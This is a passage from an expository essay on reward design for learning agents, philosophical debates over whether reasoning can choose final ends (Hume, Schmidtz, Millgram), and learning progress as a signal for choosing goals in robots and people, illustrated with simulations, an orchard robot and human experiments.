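The psychologist Clark Hull tried to trace all such judgements to bodily needs. He thought an animal explores because exploring has led to food or safety in the past. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review evidence against this. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to link exploring with food. A learned reward also loses its power unless the animal keeps experiencing it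 with the original reward, but the chance to explore stays rewarding without this pairing. Evolution seems to have made exploring rewarding in itself.

Exploring helps animals survive, so this is not surprising. But an animal that valued only food could learn that exploring leads to food, so it is less obvious why it should also value exploring. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, approach this through what became known as the optimal reward problem. The problem is to find the reward that makes a given learner do best by some other measure, such as the designer's goal or an animal's reproductive success. In symbols, the optimal reward is

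*r** = argmax E[F(*h*)], taken over all *r* in R_A.

- *A* is the learner, including its method of learning and its limits.
- R_A is the set of rewards that the learner could use, and *r* is one of them.
- *h* is the history that results when the learner spends its life in some environment, learning from *r*.
- F is the measure that scores the whole history.
- E is the average over the environments that the learner might face and over chance events within them.

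This is close to Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, with F in place of their utility function and the reward as another part of the program that the designer chooses. The learner doesn't need access to F, because it only tries to accumulate *r*.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated animal in a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. One corner had food and another had water. Each time step without hunger added one point of fitness, and a meal kept hunger away for only one step. Drinking added no fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

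The best reward function gave the animal −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1 when it was only thirsty, and 0.5 when it was neither. The animal was nearly always hungry, so it usually got slightly more reward when it wasn't thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on eating alone penalized thirst in this way. If the penalty was too large, the animal drank so much that it didn't eat often enough.

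A second experiment produced something like play. Food was inside two closed boxes, and the animal had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of more than 54,000 rewards made opening a box slightly better for a hungry animal than leaving it shut. Animals with this reward learned to open boxes while the boxes were still empty, and ate at close to their full rate as soon as food appeared. Animals with the best reward based on eating had to start learning when the food appeared.

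In both cases, the reward contained information that every animal could use, such as that water helps or that boxes are worth opening, but each animal still had to learn where the water or the boxes were. The researchers chose which features a reward could depend on, and found these rewards by simulating thousands of candidates over many lifetimes. The experiments show that such rewards exist and can help a learner, but not that a designer with one machine and no simulator could find them.

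### When a reward for food brings less food

The thirst penalty would not have helped an animal that could already work out the best route between food and water. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a designer should often give a limited agent goals that differ from the designer's own, and that the choice of goals depends on the agent's limits. They conjecture that an unlimited agent would gain nothing from different goals.

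Suppose the orchard robot is at one end of a lane eleven squares long, with an apple in the last square. It can roll forwards or backwards and picks up any apple it rolls onto, but it plans only one step ahead. If it is rewarded for apples, every move looks equally good until it is next to the apple, so it moves at random and takes 82 steps on average to get there. If it is rewarded for entering squares it hasn't visited since its last apple, it takes ten. If each new apple appears at the opposite end from the last, the robot collects about eight times as many apples when it is rewarded for new squares as when it is rewarded for apples.

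A robot that could plan ten steps ahead would also reach the apple in ten steps if it were rewarded for apples. In an open orchard, it would do better with that reward, because a robot rewarded only for reaching new squares might roll past an apple two squares away.

Sorg and colleagues found this pattern with a simulated bird that ate worms at the ends of three corridors. They rewarded the bird for eating and added a bonus for actions it had not taken recently in the same place. The bonus did not help a bird that acted at random or one that could plan at least eight steps ahead, which was enough to see every worm. For some birds in between, the bonus helped at least as much as planning two steps further.

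In three other experiments, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it had limited senses or a poor model of its world. In the first, it could not see a worm until reaching it and had no record of which corridors it had already checked. In the second, it could not tell two squares in a dark room apart. In the third, a fan blew it away from the worm, an effect its model could not represent. The table gives the number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

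| Limit | Random actions | Reward for eating | Best reward | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the hidden worm case, the comparison is with a bird that keeps track of where it has looked, and in the dark room case, it is with the best of the birds that avoid the room.

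When the worm was hidden, a bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward weighted the bonus for neglected actions much more heavily than eating. In the dark room, the bird rewarded for eating kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward penalised places where the bird's predictions were poor, so the bird took the long way round. It also included a small bonus for rarely tried actions, which kept the bird from giving up before it had learned anything.

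Sorg and colleagues also tested the best reward for the dark room in the environment with the fan, and vice versa. Each worked nearly as well in the other environment, with 78.2 worms beside the fan and 89.6 in the dark room. So a reward that suits a type of limit may work in more than one environment, though these two were very similar. The final experiment used a standard problem in which a jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. A reward for height helped at every level of detail except the coarsest.

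### Built-in evaluation without fixed behaviour

These simulated animals inherited no route to food and had to learn what to do from experience. They were very poor in instincts by Herder's or Gehlen's standard, but they all started life with a reward that made some results better than others. A reasoner without fixed behaviour can therefore still have built-in evaluation. In people, this evaluation may include signals such as pleasure and boredom, and training can give a language model dispositions it did not choose.

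Kant compared a creature guided entirely by instinct with one that has to rely on reason. These experiments suggest a third possibility, in which a creature inherits standards for judging results and uses learning or reasoning to find out what meets them. Such a creature can adapt to a blocked path or a new kind of fruit, unlike one that follows a fixed routine. It also has a basis for choosing, which a robot with no utilities lacks.

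Built-in evaluation can still mislead. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, distinguish the environment an agent is adapted to from the one an observer tests it in. The robot rewarded for new squares does well when each apple appears at the opposite end of the lane. If apples always fell in the same place, the reward would lead it to keep leaving that place. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, describe a method for improving a reward during an agent's lifetime, which could help, though the designer's goal still determines what counts as an improvement.

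A built-in reward may also leave many choices undecided. If the robot is in the middle of an unexplored orchard, a reward for entering new squares gives it a reason to move but no reason to prefer one direction, because all eight lead to new squares.

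## Whether reasoning can choose final ends

People sometimes question whether their goals are worth pursuing, unlike a robot rewarded for entering new squares. A woman of forty may wonder whether money matters as much as she used to think, and conclude that it doesn't. Philosophers disagree about whether she can reach that conclusion by reasoning or has only come to want something else.

### The case for instrumentalism

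In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) defines instrumentalism as the view that people can choose the means to their ends more or less rationally, but that the ends themselves cannot be more or less rational. His one exception is that reason can favour one end over another if the choice affects how far a person attains her ends.

The classic argument for this view comes from David Hume. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says that he wants to stay healthy, and that he wants to stay healthy because illness is painful. If someone asks why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. The argument behind the example runs as follows:

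1. To judge an end, a reasoner needs a standard to judge it by.
2. Facts alone don't supply one. The fact that smoking shortens lives gives someone a reason to stop only if she wants to live longer or cares about something else that smoking harms.
3. The standard must therefore be something she already cares about, which means another of her ends.
4. If she judges the first end by how well it serves the second, she is judging it as a means.
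5. She can't go on like this for ever. If she goes round in a circle, wanting health in order to work and work in order to stay healthy, she has no reason to care about either.
6. Her reasoning must therefore start from some ends that it does not justify.

Simon described the same regress when he said that reasoning needs values as inputs. The argument is hard to answer for anyone who accepts the second premise, but philosophers who think that some facts are reasons for everyone, whatever they want, reject that premise.

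Instrumentalism is strongest when its defenders admit how much reasoning can change what people pursue. A man may stop wanting to visit a lake when he learns that it has dried up. He may find that two of his ends conflict and drop the one he cares about less. He may even be wrong about what he wants. On Fehige's account, something matters to a person if she would be pleased to imagine it fully and accurately, or displeased to imagine its opposite. A father repairing a tap isn't thinking about his children, but they still matter to him because the thought of their happiness would please him. Fehige adds conditions to handle awkward cases, such as a drug that makes someone enthusiastic about everything. A person can therefore give up a goal after picturing it more accurately, but whether it matters to her still depends on what pleases her.

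The philosopher Candace Vogler defends a more modest view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, she holds that whenever, or almost whenever, people have reason to do something, one of their reasons is that it is part of what they are doing or a step towards finishing it. Someone making a salad has this kind of reason to chop nuts, but no longer has it once the salad is finished. Vogler accepts that there are other practical considerations, so her view leaves more room for reasoning about ends than Fehige's definition does.

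### Making a vague end more specific

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends and not about the ends themselves. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, David Wiggins argued that such deliberation includes more than the search for means. Many ends are so vague that a person has to work out what would count as achieving them before looking for means. Richardson (1994) developed a full theory of this kind of reasoning in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* and argued that people can use it to settle their ends rationally.

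Specifying an end means adding detail to it, so that achieving the more detailed end is a way of achieving the vaguer one. Suppose a student called Kate wants her work to help people. This aim is too vague for her to choose between studying law, medicine and plumbing. She might narrow it to helping people who are ill, then to doing so with her hands, and arrive at surgery. If Kate becomes a surgeon, her helping consists of operating on patients. Surgery is not a means to helping people in the way that a bus is a means of getting to the hospital.

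Kate may also want a family life and learn that surgeons are often on call in the evenings. She could look for a branch of medicine with regular hours, or decide that weekends at home would be enough. Either way, she redefines one of her ends to fit the other.

An instrumentalist can say that Kate is still serving ends she already had. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, gives the example of a person who wants aerobic exercise and could either run two miles or ride a stationary bicycle. He can compare them by asking which is easier on his knees, which takes less time and whether the noise will bother the neighbours. If these considerations favour neither option, he can only pick one. On the instrumentalist's view, Kate likewise either chooses surgery because her other ends favour it or just picks it.

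Kate's other ends may be vaguer than this reply assumes. "A family life" is no more definite than "helping people", so she can't use one as a fixed measure for the other and has to work out both together. The fourth premise of the Humean argument leaves out this kind of reasoning, in which Kate judges surgery without treating it as a means. But specification always starts with an end, so it doesn't explain how Kate could reason herself out of wanting to help people, or what she could do if she had no idea what she wanted.

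### Ends that a person achieves by acquiring ends

In Schmidtz's own version of the story, Kate starts as a teenager who knows only that she wants a career. She settles on surgery, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake.

Schmidtz calls Kate's teenage goal a maieutic end, meaning an end that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. The word comes from the Greek for midwifery. When Kate settles on surgery, she achieves her maieutic end and acquires a new final end. Her choice is rational because it serves a purpose she already has.

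Schmidtz argues that a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her later reasons for pursuing it, so Kate could choose surgery in order to have a career and later pursue it as a final end. When he began to cultivate a love of writing, he may have known that people who love to write do well at research universities. He thinks he might still want to write after he retires, when it can no longer help his career. Similarly, a student with mixed feelings about every subject may choose philosophy partly because she expects to come to value it for itself.

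Suppose Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige. If she stopped caring about prestige, she would lose her reason to continue. But she achieves the goal of settling on a career as soon as she settles on one, and her reasons for operating don't depend on that goal. She may still value having a career. Schmidtz compares this to owning a car. The car is valuable to him while it is parked, but he has to chase it only if the brake fails and it rolls down the hill. Similarly, Kate would have to look for a career again only if she came to reject surgery.

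A maieutic end gives very little guidance about which end to adopt. If the orchard robot's only end were to have something to pursue, counting stones would satisfy it as well as picking apples would. Kate has more guidance because, as Schmidtz points out, most people find themselves wanting to survive and to be good at what they do, without ever having chosen these ends. They need a reason to give up such ends but not to keep them, so they can use them as a fairly stable basis for judging the ends they might adopt.

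Kate did not choose the goal of settling on a career or the wish to be competent, so her reasoning still starts from ends that it has not justified. Fehige's definition even allows for her choice, because she adopts surgery to attain ends she already has. Schmidtz's example therefore does not refute the Humean conclusion, though it does show that people can choose a final end for good reasons, contrary to the philosopher Bertrand Russell's remark, which Schmidtz quotes, that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends".

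### The argument from design

The American philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks instrumentalism is a good theory for some species other than humans. In *Serial Hyperspecializers, and How They Think* (2006), he considers which ways of choosing goals would suit different kinds of creature, and then asks which kind people are.

Some species, such as weeds, spread through many niches (ways of living in an environment) without fitting any of them closely, while others fit one niche very well. Millgram's example of the second kind is a migrating bird with long legs for standing in a southern marsh and a beak shaped for scooping up fish and frogs there. When the season changes, it feels an urge to fly north, where it nests in the crevices of a cliff. The bird doesn't need to reconsider this urge, because the urge fits the niche as well as its legs do. But if the marsh dried up, the bird could not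 work out what to want instead.

A designer might hope to build a creature that spreads widely but fits each niche as well as a specialist does, by giving it an adaptable body and changing its behaviour from place to place. Millgram calls one such creature Piltdown Man, after a hoax in which somebody passed off a human skull and an ape's jaw as the remains of an early human. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, quotes the published version of the argument, in which Piltdown Men "load a program appropriate to that environment from a database of available strategies" and run it until they die. One born by the sea becomes a fisherman, and one born in the mountains becomes a yak herder. If the fish disappear, the fisherman cannot learn to herd yaks, though his children might.

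Instrumentalism suits Piltdown Man because his goals come with his program. Natural selection, or a slow cultural process like it, has fitted that program to a long-lasting way of life. He would gain little by questioning its goals even if he could, so he only needs to find the best means to them. Migrating birds also fit the theory, except that they reason less about means.

Millgram thinks that people are "serial hyperspecializers", who can take up one highly specialised way of life after another, and invent new ones. His argument has five steps:

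1. Stored goals fit only niches that have lasted long enough for selection or tradition to shape goals to them.
2. People enter niches that are new or short-lived, such as inking comics or running an adventure travel agency, and they can change niches more than once in a lifetime.
3. They therefore can't rely on stored goals alone, and have to work out new goals and standards as they go.
4. If they do this intelligently, they must be able to reason about their highest goals, not just about subgoals.
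5. They can't judge their first attempts by the standards of the new niche, because they haven't developed any. They need signals of success and failure that work in very different niches.

Millgram asks what this way of thinking is good for, not how it evolved. We can likewise say that eyes solve the problem of seeing without knowing how they evolved. He doubts that natural selection favoured serial hyperspecialisation, because early human societies probably had too few different roles for it to be an advantage.

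The second step doesn't hold equally for everyone. Lumsden and Ulatowski, in *Casting Light Upon the Great Endarkenment*, argue that many people are closer to Piltdown Man than Millgram suggests. When machines take over a trade, some workers can't move to a new one. Great specialists can be stuck too, as the chess champion Bobby Fischer seems to have been. Millgram himself accepts that people become less flexible with age, and that some goals, such as those involving food, sleep and reproduction, are fairly hard to change. He also grants that Piltdown Man's strategy may work better in very poor or war-torn societies. His argument requires only that some people revise their highest goals by reasoning, since instrumentalism is the view that nobody can.

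Walden adds that people can't invent a way of life alone. A comics inker needs someone to write the stories, and a professor of French needs students and colleagues who treat her as a professor. Most new occupations are modified versions of older ones, and they succeed only if the right people recognise them. Anyone deciding what to become therefore has to consider what others will accept, which makes Piltdown Man's database look more like a society's stock of roles than it did at first.

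The step from new niches to new final goals is more doubtful. A person might carry a few stored goals, such as income, company and respect, into every niche and work out the rest as subgoals. An inker could learn to care about the thickness of a line because editors pay for good lines. The simulated animals in the optimal reward problem learned new behaviour without choosing what to value. To rule out the possibility that people's new goals are only subgoals, Millgram has to show that the signals in his fifth step do more than indicate how well people are serving goals they already have.

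A way of thinking can be useful without being rational. Millgram points out that people tend to overrate their looks and driving, which may protect them from depression but doesn't make the beliefs reasonable. He concedes that an argument from design can't by itself show that reasoning about ends is rational, and he leaves that part of the case to his earlier work on practical induction.

### Learning from experience what matters

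Practical induction means generalising from experience about what to do and what to pursue. In Millgram's example, someone who photographs people notices that she is always awkward with her models, dislikes the pictures and feels miserable. When she animates clay figures, time passes quickly and she enjoys getting better at it. She concludes that she should give her time to clay. She reaches this conclusion about what to aim at by noticing a pattern, as she might reach a conclusion about the weather.

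Her evidence includes pleasure and displeasure, which Millgram thinks track how fast a person's welfare is changing. If her welfare rises from 10 to 14 on some scale over a month and then stays there, she feels good during the month, and then the feeling fades. Someone whose welfare has just fallen from 20 to 14 feels bad, even though both are now at the same level. Disappointment leads people to lower their ambitions and success leads them to raise them, similar to how aspiration levels move in Simon's model. But Millgram thinks these signals can also lead a person to replace a goal altogether.

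Interest and boredom direct attention. A newcomer to a field can't look into everything, so she needs some sense of what is worth looking into. People can train this sense. Philosophy teachers try to develop their students' sense of which problems are interesting, and sometimes succeed, although natural selection can't have prepared anyone for academic philosophy. Frustration and a feeling of growing competence help people decide whether to stay in a niche or leave it.

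The photographer could do her induction badly. If her only experience is one winter of photographing people in a cold studio with models who arrived late, she has learned little about photography and should try it under better conditions before giving it up. In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram suggests testing the parts of a large goal that are most likely to disappoint. Someone who dreams of owning a restaurant might first work in a kitchen on Saturday nights. People can do this kind of induction carefully or carelessly, which is a good reason to call it reasoning rather than just a change of taste.

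The signals can also mislead in the short run. Parents often find looking after small children tedious and frustrating, and Millgram notes that they have to override these signals rather than switch to another activity. A parent who generalised from one bad week would draw the wrong lesson, though it is hard to say in advance how many weeks would be enough to judge by.

Practical induction can guide a person whose goals have no common scale. Millgram describes a woman who divides her time between medical journalism, installation art and a country house. As a journalist she can rank clients by prestige, and as an artist she can judge which exhibition is better, but she cannot use either set of standards to decide whether to write another article or work on her garden. If one activity keeps going well and another keeps going badly, she can move some time from the second to the first without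 comparing the value of articles and gardening, and without the fixed order of urgency that Selten's robot needed to do something similar.

Lumsden and Ulatowski think that Millgram should give more weight to people who have several specialisms at once. They imagine two physicists who play golf. One uses physics to think about wind and humidity as she plays, while the other has to forget physics and think in the terms his coach taught him. The second physicist has two sets of concepts that he can't combine, and Lumsden and Ulatowski suspect that this is common. If so, many people have no single system of goals for their reasoning to start from.

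### How different kinds of agent fail

A person who followed feedback everywhere would do badly in some situations. In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) extends bounded rationality from deciding what to do to carrying it out. An agent, in his sense, stays on course despite obstacles. If someone kicks a ball across a car park towards her car, a gust of wind or a passing child may stop it from getting there, but if she walks to the car herself, she leans into the wind and goes round the child.

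Good reasons to do something else can also lead an agent to abandon a goal. A friend of Millgram's decided to keep some time free for her own sanity, but a colleague might be injured and need her to teach a class, or her hard drive might crash. Each interruption could justify giving up her free time, but if she gave it up every time, she would never have any. Millgram argues that each way of sticking to a goal works in some environments and fails in others.

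An agent driven by desires has nothing to do when its desires no longer apply. A courtier who cares only about his standing among the nobility has no goal left after a revolution abolishes the aristocracy, and a peasant who works only because he is hungry doesn't know what to do once food is plentiful.

The planner in Bratman's theory can stick to a plan when a desire fades, but needs a fairly predictable world. Vogler observed that planning works in a society where other people also plan and where most people can cope with a few surprises. Someone so poor that every small unexpected bill upsets her arrangements can't carry out a long plan, and neither can someone living in a collapsed state.

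Agents driven by feedback do more of what goes well and less of what goes badly. They can find new goals when the old ones become pointless, so they may cope where the courtier could not. But nicotine or heroin can act directly on the feelings they use as feedback, and the agents may end up caring about nothing but the drug. Agents driven only by desires or plans don't have this weakness.

Millgram concludes that we have no clear idea of an ideal agent to compare real agents with. One candidate is an agent that switches between these designs as circumstances change. Millgram compares this agent to the hero of Woody Allen's film *Zelig*, who fits in wherever he goes. Zelig might fit in out of fear in a hostile society, and because he shares its ideals in a newly founded kibbutz. If even his reasons for fitting in change, it is hard to see what makes fitting in a single continuing mission.

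Bounded optimality could rank even an agent that kept switching designs, but only by the designer's utility function. A person deciding whether to change her goals has no such function to consult.

A change of goals is especially hard when it also requires new standards for what counts as a reason. In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) imagines a Jewish philosopher in Germany in the early 1930s who has always taken his supervisor's advice, ignored wild rumours and kept politics out of career decisions. These policies were sensible until the Nazis came to power, when he had to abandon them to survive. Millgram argues that policies like those in Bratman's theory suit only parts of a life, because a person can't use them to decide when to drop them.

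In *Agency in search of a function*, Crowe (2018) is mildly sceptical that philosophers will find anything that can guide people from one such part of life to the next. Crowe's doubt applies to feelings as well as policies. The philosopher's growing fear might have been good evidence that he should leave, but he had learned to discount such fear by following his policy of ignoring rumours. Practical induction would have helped him only slowly, since he had little similar experience to generalise from.

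### Whether the signals are fixed goals after all

Pleasure, boredom and frustration are largely built in. An instrumentalist can therefore object that Millgram's account still relies on fixed ends, only more general ones. On this view, the photographer always wanted work she would enjoy, and she learned from experience that clay provides it. If, as in Fehige's account of desire, wanting something means that an accurate thought of it would please her, then working with clay only showed her what she already wanted. The same could be true of Simon's organism that doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has tasted some.

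Millgram replies that a signal is different from a goal. He thinks the early utilitarians were right that pleasure and pain matter enormously in people's lives, but wrong to infer that pleasure must be what people aim for. A driver watches the fuel gauge closely, but a full reading isn't her goal, and she gets the gauge repaired if it sticks at "full". Someone who only wanted pleasure would have no objection to a harmless pill that made every activity equally delightful, but the photographer might well refuse it because she could no longer tell whether her work was going well.

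The distinction is sound, but a fuel gauge measures fuel, and the driver has a fixed interest in not running out. The instrumentalist can say that pleasure also measures something a person has a fixed interest in, such as survival, reproduction or health. Millgram answers that a person can revise these goals too. She may get everything she wants and still feel that she is failing, which is evidence that she wants the wrong things. She might even learn from experience that her own survival doesn't matter much to her, and if pleasure can teach her that, it does more than measure how well she is surviving.

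Millgram adds a dilemma about goals like health. After a mastectomy, one operation may restore an office worker to health, while a photographer who has to lift heavy equipment needs a different one. An idea of health vague enough to apply to both women doesn't help either choose an operation, but one definite enough to guide the photographer no longer suits the office worker. Experience can also lead a person to reject a definite idea of health. Millgram cites the French Decadents, who thought they had learned that health was undesirable.

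The reply about survival is a serious objection to instrumentalism as people usually understand it. A woman who gives up a final goal because pursuing it has repeatedly gone badly has treated her experience as evidence against the goal itself, not against its usefulness as a means to some other goal. She could have weighed that evidence well or badly. An instrumentalist could call her giving up the goal a mere change of desire, but would then have to explain why someone who gave up photography after one cold winter seems to have made a mistake.

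The dilemma about health is less convincing, because a definite rule can still lead to different actions in different places. The reward for entering new squares is exact, yet the robot following it takes a different route in every orchard. Human signals could depend on a similar rule, too complicated for anyone to state, that stays fixed while every goal a person could name changes. This is possible even though people can train their sense of what is interesting, because the way they respond to training may itself be built in.

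Walden raises a different doubt about the signals. He doesn't see why pleasure and pain must play this guiding role for every creature that can revise its own way of life. He imagines a potential sadist considering whether to give them a different role. If people can make such a choice, they can question even the signals. But the sadist would need some basis for deciding, and if he judged each option by how it felt, he would already be giving feelings the role he was supposed to be reconsidering.

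Millgram's reply makes it plausible that no particular goal has to stay fixed, but not that people can reason about goals without taking anything as given. Reasoning about facts also requires something given. People don't choose how their eyes respond to light, yet they can still find out by looking whether there are apples beyond the hedge. The comparison works only if feelings can be accurate or inaccurate about something in a person's life, as eyesight can be about an orchard. Millgram assumes they can, since he says that the signals track welfare and that drugs can corrupt them. If he is right, the photographer learned something about which ends are worth having. If the signals track nothing beyond themselves, she learned only what she would enjoy, and an instrumentalist can accept every step of her reasoning.

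## Learning progress and other signals for selecting goals

Millgram's photographer took up clay animation partly because she enjoyed getting better at it. Improvement is easier to measure than welfare. Roboticists have built machines that select what to practise based on how fast they are improving, and psychologists have tested whether people do the same.

This kind of signal can only rank goals that a reasoner has already thought of. *Understanding goal selection through human limitations*, a 2025 preprint, divides choosing a goal into three problems: consideration (which goals come to mind), evaluation (how much each is worth) and feasibility (whether the person could achieve it). The preprint explains people's choices by their cognitive limits instead of by an evolved reward, because an evolved reward can't easily explain how quickly people revalue goals when circumstances change.

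### Three problems in choosing a goal

Memory and attention limit which goals come to mind. Someone with a free Saturday could do thousands of things but may think of only five. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) report that people often reuse or recombine goals they have pursued before. People also pick up goals from those around them, which psychologists call "goal contagion". In *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning*, Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025) report that people and machines overlook good options in similar ways.

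Evaluating a goal is hard because it takes so much computation. A student would have to predict decades of her life to work out what becoming a doctor is worth. Molinaro and Collins describe some methods that need less. The student can judge by how similar goals turned out, estimate the salary and what it would buy, or notice that people like her want to be doctors. Copying others takes the least calculation, but it can mislead her if they chose badly.

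Evaluation can also be circular, because a goal changes how good an outcome seems. A runner who finishes a marathon in four hours and ten minutes is disappointed if she was aiming for four hours and delighted if she was aiming for five. If she chose her target only by how pleased she expected to be with the result, she would choose an easy one, such as eight hours. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes a way to avoid this circularity. A goal sorts situations into groups by how well they meet it, and an agent can choose a goal whose groups are as fine as possible while it still has the resources to reach all of them. This fits goals to an agent's limits but leaves much of the choice undecided. "Be on the dock" and "stay off the dock" sort the orchard robot's situations into the same two groups, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

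Feasibility is hard to judge because a reasoner lacks information about what it could learn to do. A student with a month before her exams should study the subjects in which extra time will help her most. But the best timetable depends heavily on the shape of her learning curve in each subject, which she can't know until she has studied them.

### What learning progress measures

Learning progress is the rate at which competence at a goal is changing. Ideally, a learner would know how much better it would get with more practice. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define this as

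LP(*g*) = P(*g*, *t* + *k*) − P(*g*, *t*),

where P(*g*, *t*) is the learner's chance of achieving goal *g* at time *t*, and *k* is the number of further attempts at it. Since the learner can't observe its future, most methods use the improvement over the last *k* attempts instead and assume that it will continue.

Suppose the orchard robot has practised four activities and divides its next practice session in proportion to its progress on each.

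| Activity | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling in a straight line | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Finding apples in long grass | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 71% |
| Catching apples as they fall | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| Docking in the dark | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 24% |

The total progress is 0.21, so searching long grass gets 0.15/0.21, or about 71%, of the time. The robot gives little time to rolling straight, which it has nearly mastered, and none to catching apples, which may be impossible with its slow arm. As it gets good at searching grass, its progress there will slow and it will spend more time on docking.

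Simpler rules go wrong more easily. A robot that always practised what it did best would roll in straight lines all day, while one that always practised what it did worst would keep missing falling apples. A rule that favours success rates near 50% would work for these four activities. But if the robot could also practise guessing coin tosses, this rule would keep selecting that activity, because the robot would always succeed half the time, even though it would make no learning progress.

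Many researchers measure learning progress as the absolute value of the change in performance, so that a fall counts as much as a rise. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a learner may explore less well if the formula omits absolute values. Forgetting is one reason to include them. If the robot's success at rolling straight dropped from 0.95 to 0.80, the absolute change of 0.15 would lead it to practise rolling straight again.

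The absolute value also makes chance look more like progress. If the robot guesses ten coin tosses and then ten more, its two success rates will differ by about 0.18 on average, which is more than its real progress in the long grass. Counting only rises would halve this false progress, and comparing two sets of 100 guesses would reduce the average difference to about 0.06. The robot therefore has to practise a task it can't learn many times to find out that it isn't learning.

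Keeping track of progress takes little memory. Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer (2021), in *Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, describe a method that stores two running averages for each activity. After each attempt, the learner updates an average M by the rule

new M = old M + α(*x* − old M),

where *x* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A larger α gives more weight to recent attempts. The learner uses a large α for one average and a smaller one for the other, and takes the gap between them as its progress. If both averages start at 0.5, with α at 0.2 and 0.1, three successes in a row raise them to about 0.74 and 0.64, a gap of about 0.11. If the successes continue, both averages approach 1 and the gap closes. The orchard robot could follow fifteen activities this way with its thirty notes.

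### What people practise when they can choose

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested whether people use learning progress. They analysed the choices of 382 people in an online game about four families of monsters. On each turn, a player saw a monster from one family, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food they liked. In the next, they differed in two features but only one determined the food, and in the third, the combination of both did. The fourth family's tastes were random, so nobody could learn them. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 turns in which they could choose any family.

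The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all the families and to expect a test. These players spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. The other 186 had no instruction to learn and favoured the easiest family, with 33% of their turns. Even so, 52 of them (28%) mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 (45%) of those expecting a test. (The article's text gives different percentages for mastering all three, but they match its counts of people who mastered exactly two.)

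Ten and colleagues then modelled how attractive each family was to a player as

*w*₁ × recent success rate + *w*₂ × learning progress,

and estimated the two weights for each player. This model explained the choices of more than 70% of players better than a model with only one of the signals did. The researchers also compared players who responded mainly to progress with players who mainly sought low success rates. Of the players who responded to progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, against 35% of those who sought low success rates. Many of the latter drifted to the random family after about 80 turns.

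The comparison doesn't show that following progress caused people to learn more, because the researchers sorted players by the choices they had made. People in general didn't seek progress, either. On a common scale, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 in the group without a learning goal and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both. Many players must therefore have had negative weights, meaning they tended to leave a family while their success rate there was changing. The experiment is good evidence that progress affects people's choices, but weaker evidence that most people seek it.

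Later work suggests that people combine several signals. Ten and colleagues reanalysed data from 159 players who had no learning goal, considering success rate, uncertainty and the change in each. Models with three or four of these signals generally explained the players' choices better than models with fewer. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that adults were more likely to stay with an activity while they were making more progress, and that both expected progress and novelty influenced which activity they chose next. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 children with a touchscreen game and found that they also preferred activities that were newer and offered more progress.

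### Progress before the first success

A person trying to open a combination lock may fail fifty times and then succeed. If she never repeats a combination, each failure is progress because it leaves fewer to try. But the usual measure of progress is change in success rate, and hers stays at zero throughout the failures, so by that measure she should give up.

Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024), call this latent learning progress. They measure it by the share of possible solutions that a person has not yet tried:

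distance from solution = 1 − (sequences tried / sequences possible).

The distance starts at 1 and drops to 0 when the person finds the solution. If there are 12 possible sequences and she has ruled out 6, the distance is 0.5, and her next new attempt has a one-in-six chance of working, up from one in twelve at the start.

They tested the idea with 175 university students, who played apprentice alchemists. On each of 144 turns, a student chose one of six potions and tried to brew it by adding ingredients in the right order. Some potions needed two ingredients and had 12 possible recipes, and others needed four and had 24. Each recipe stayed the same throughout, and the game showed whether an attempt had worked. The students earned nothing for brewing a potion, and they didn't know there would be a test at the end.

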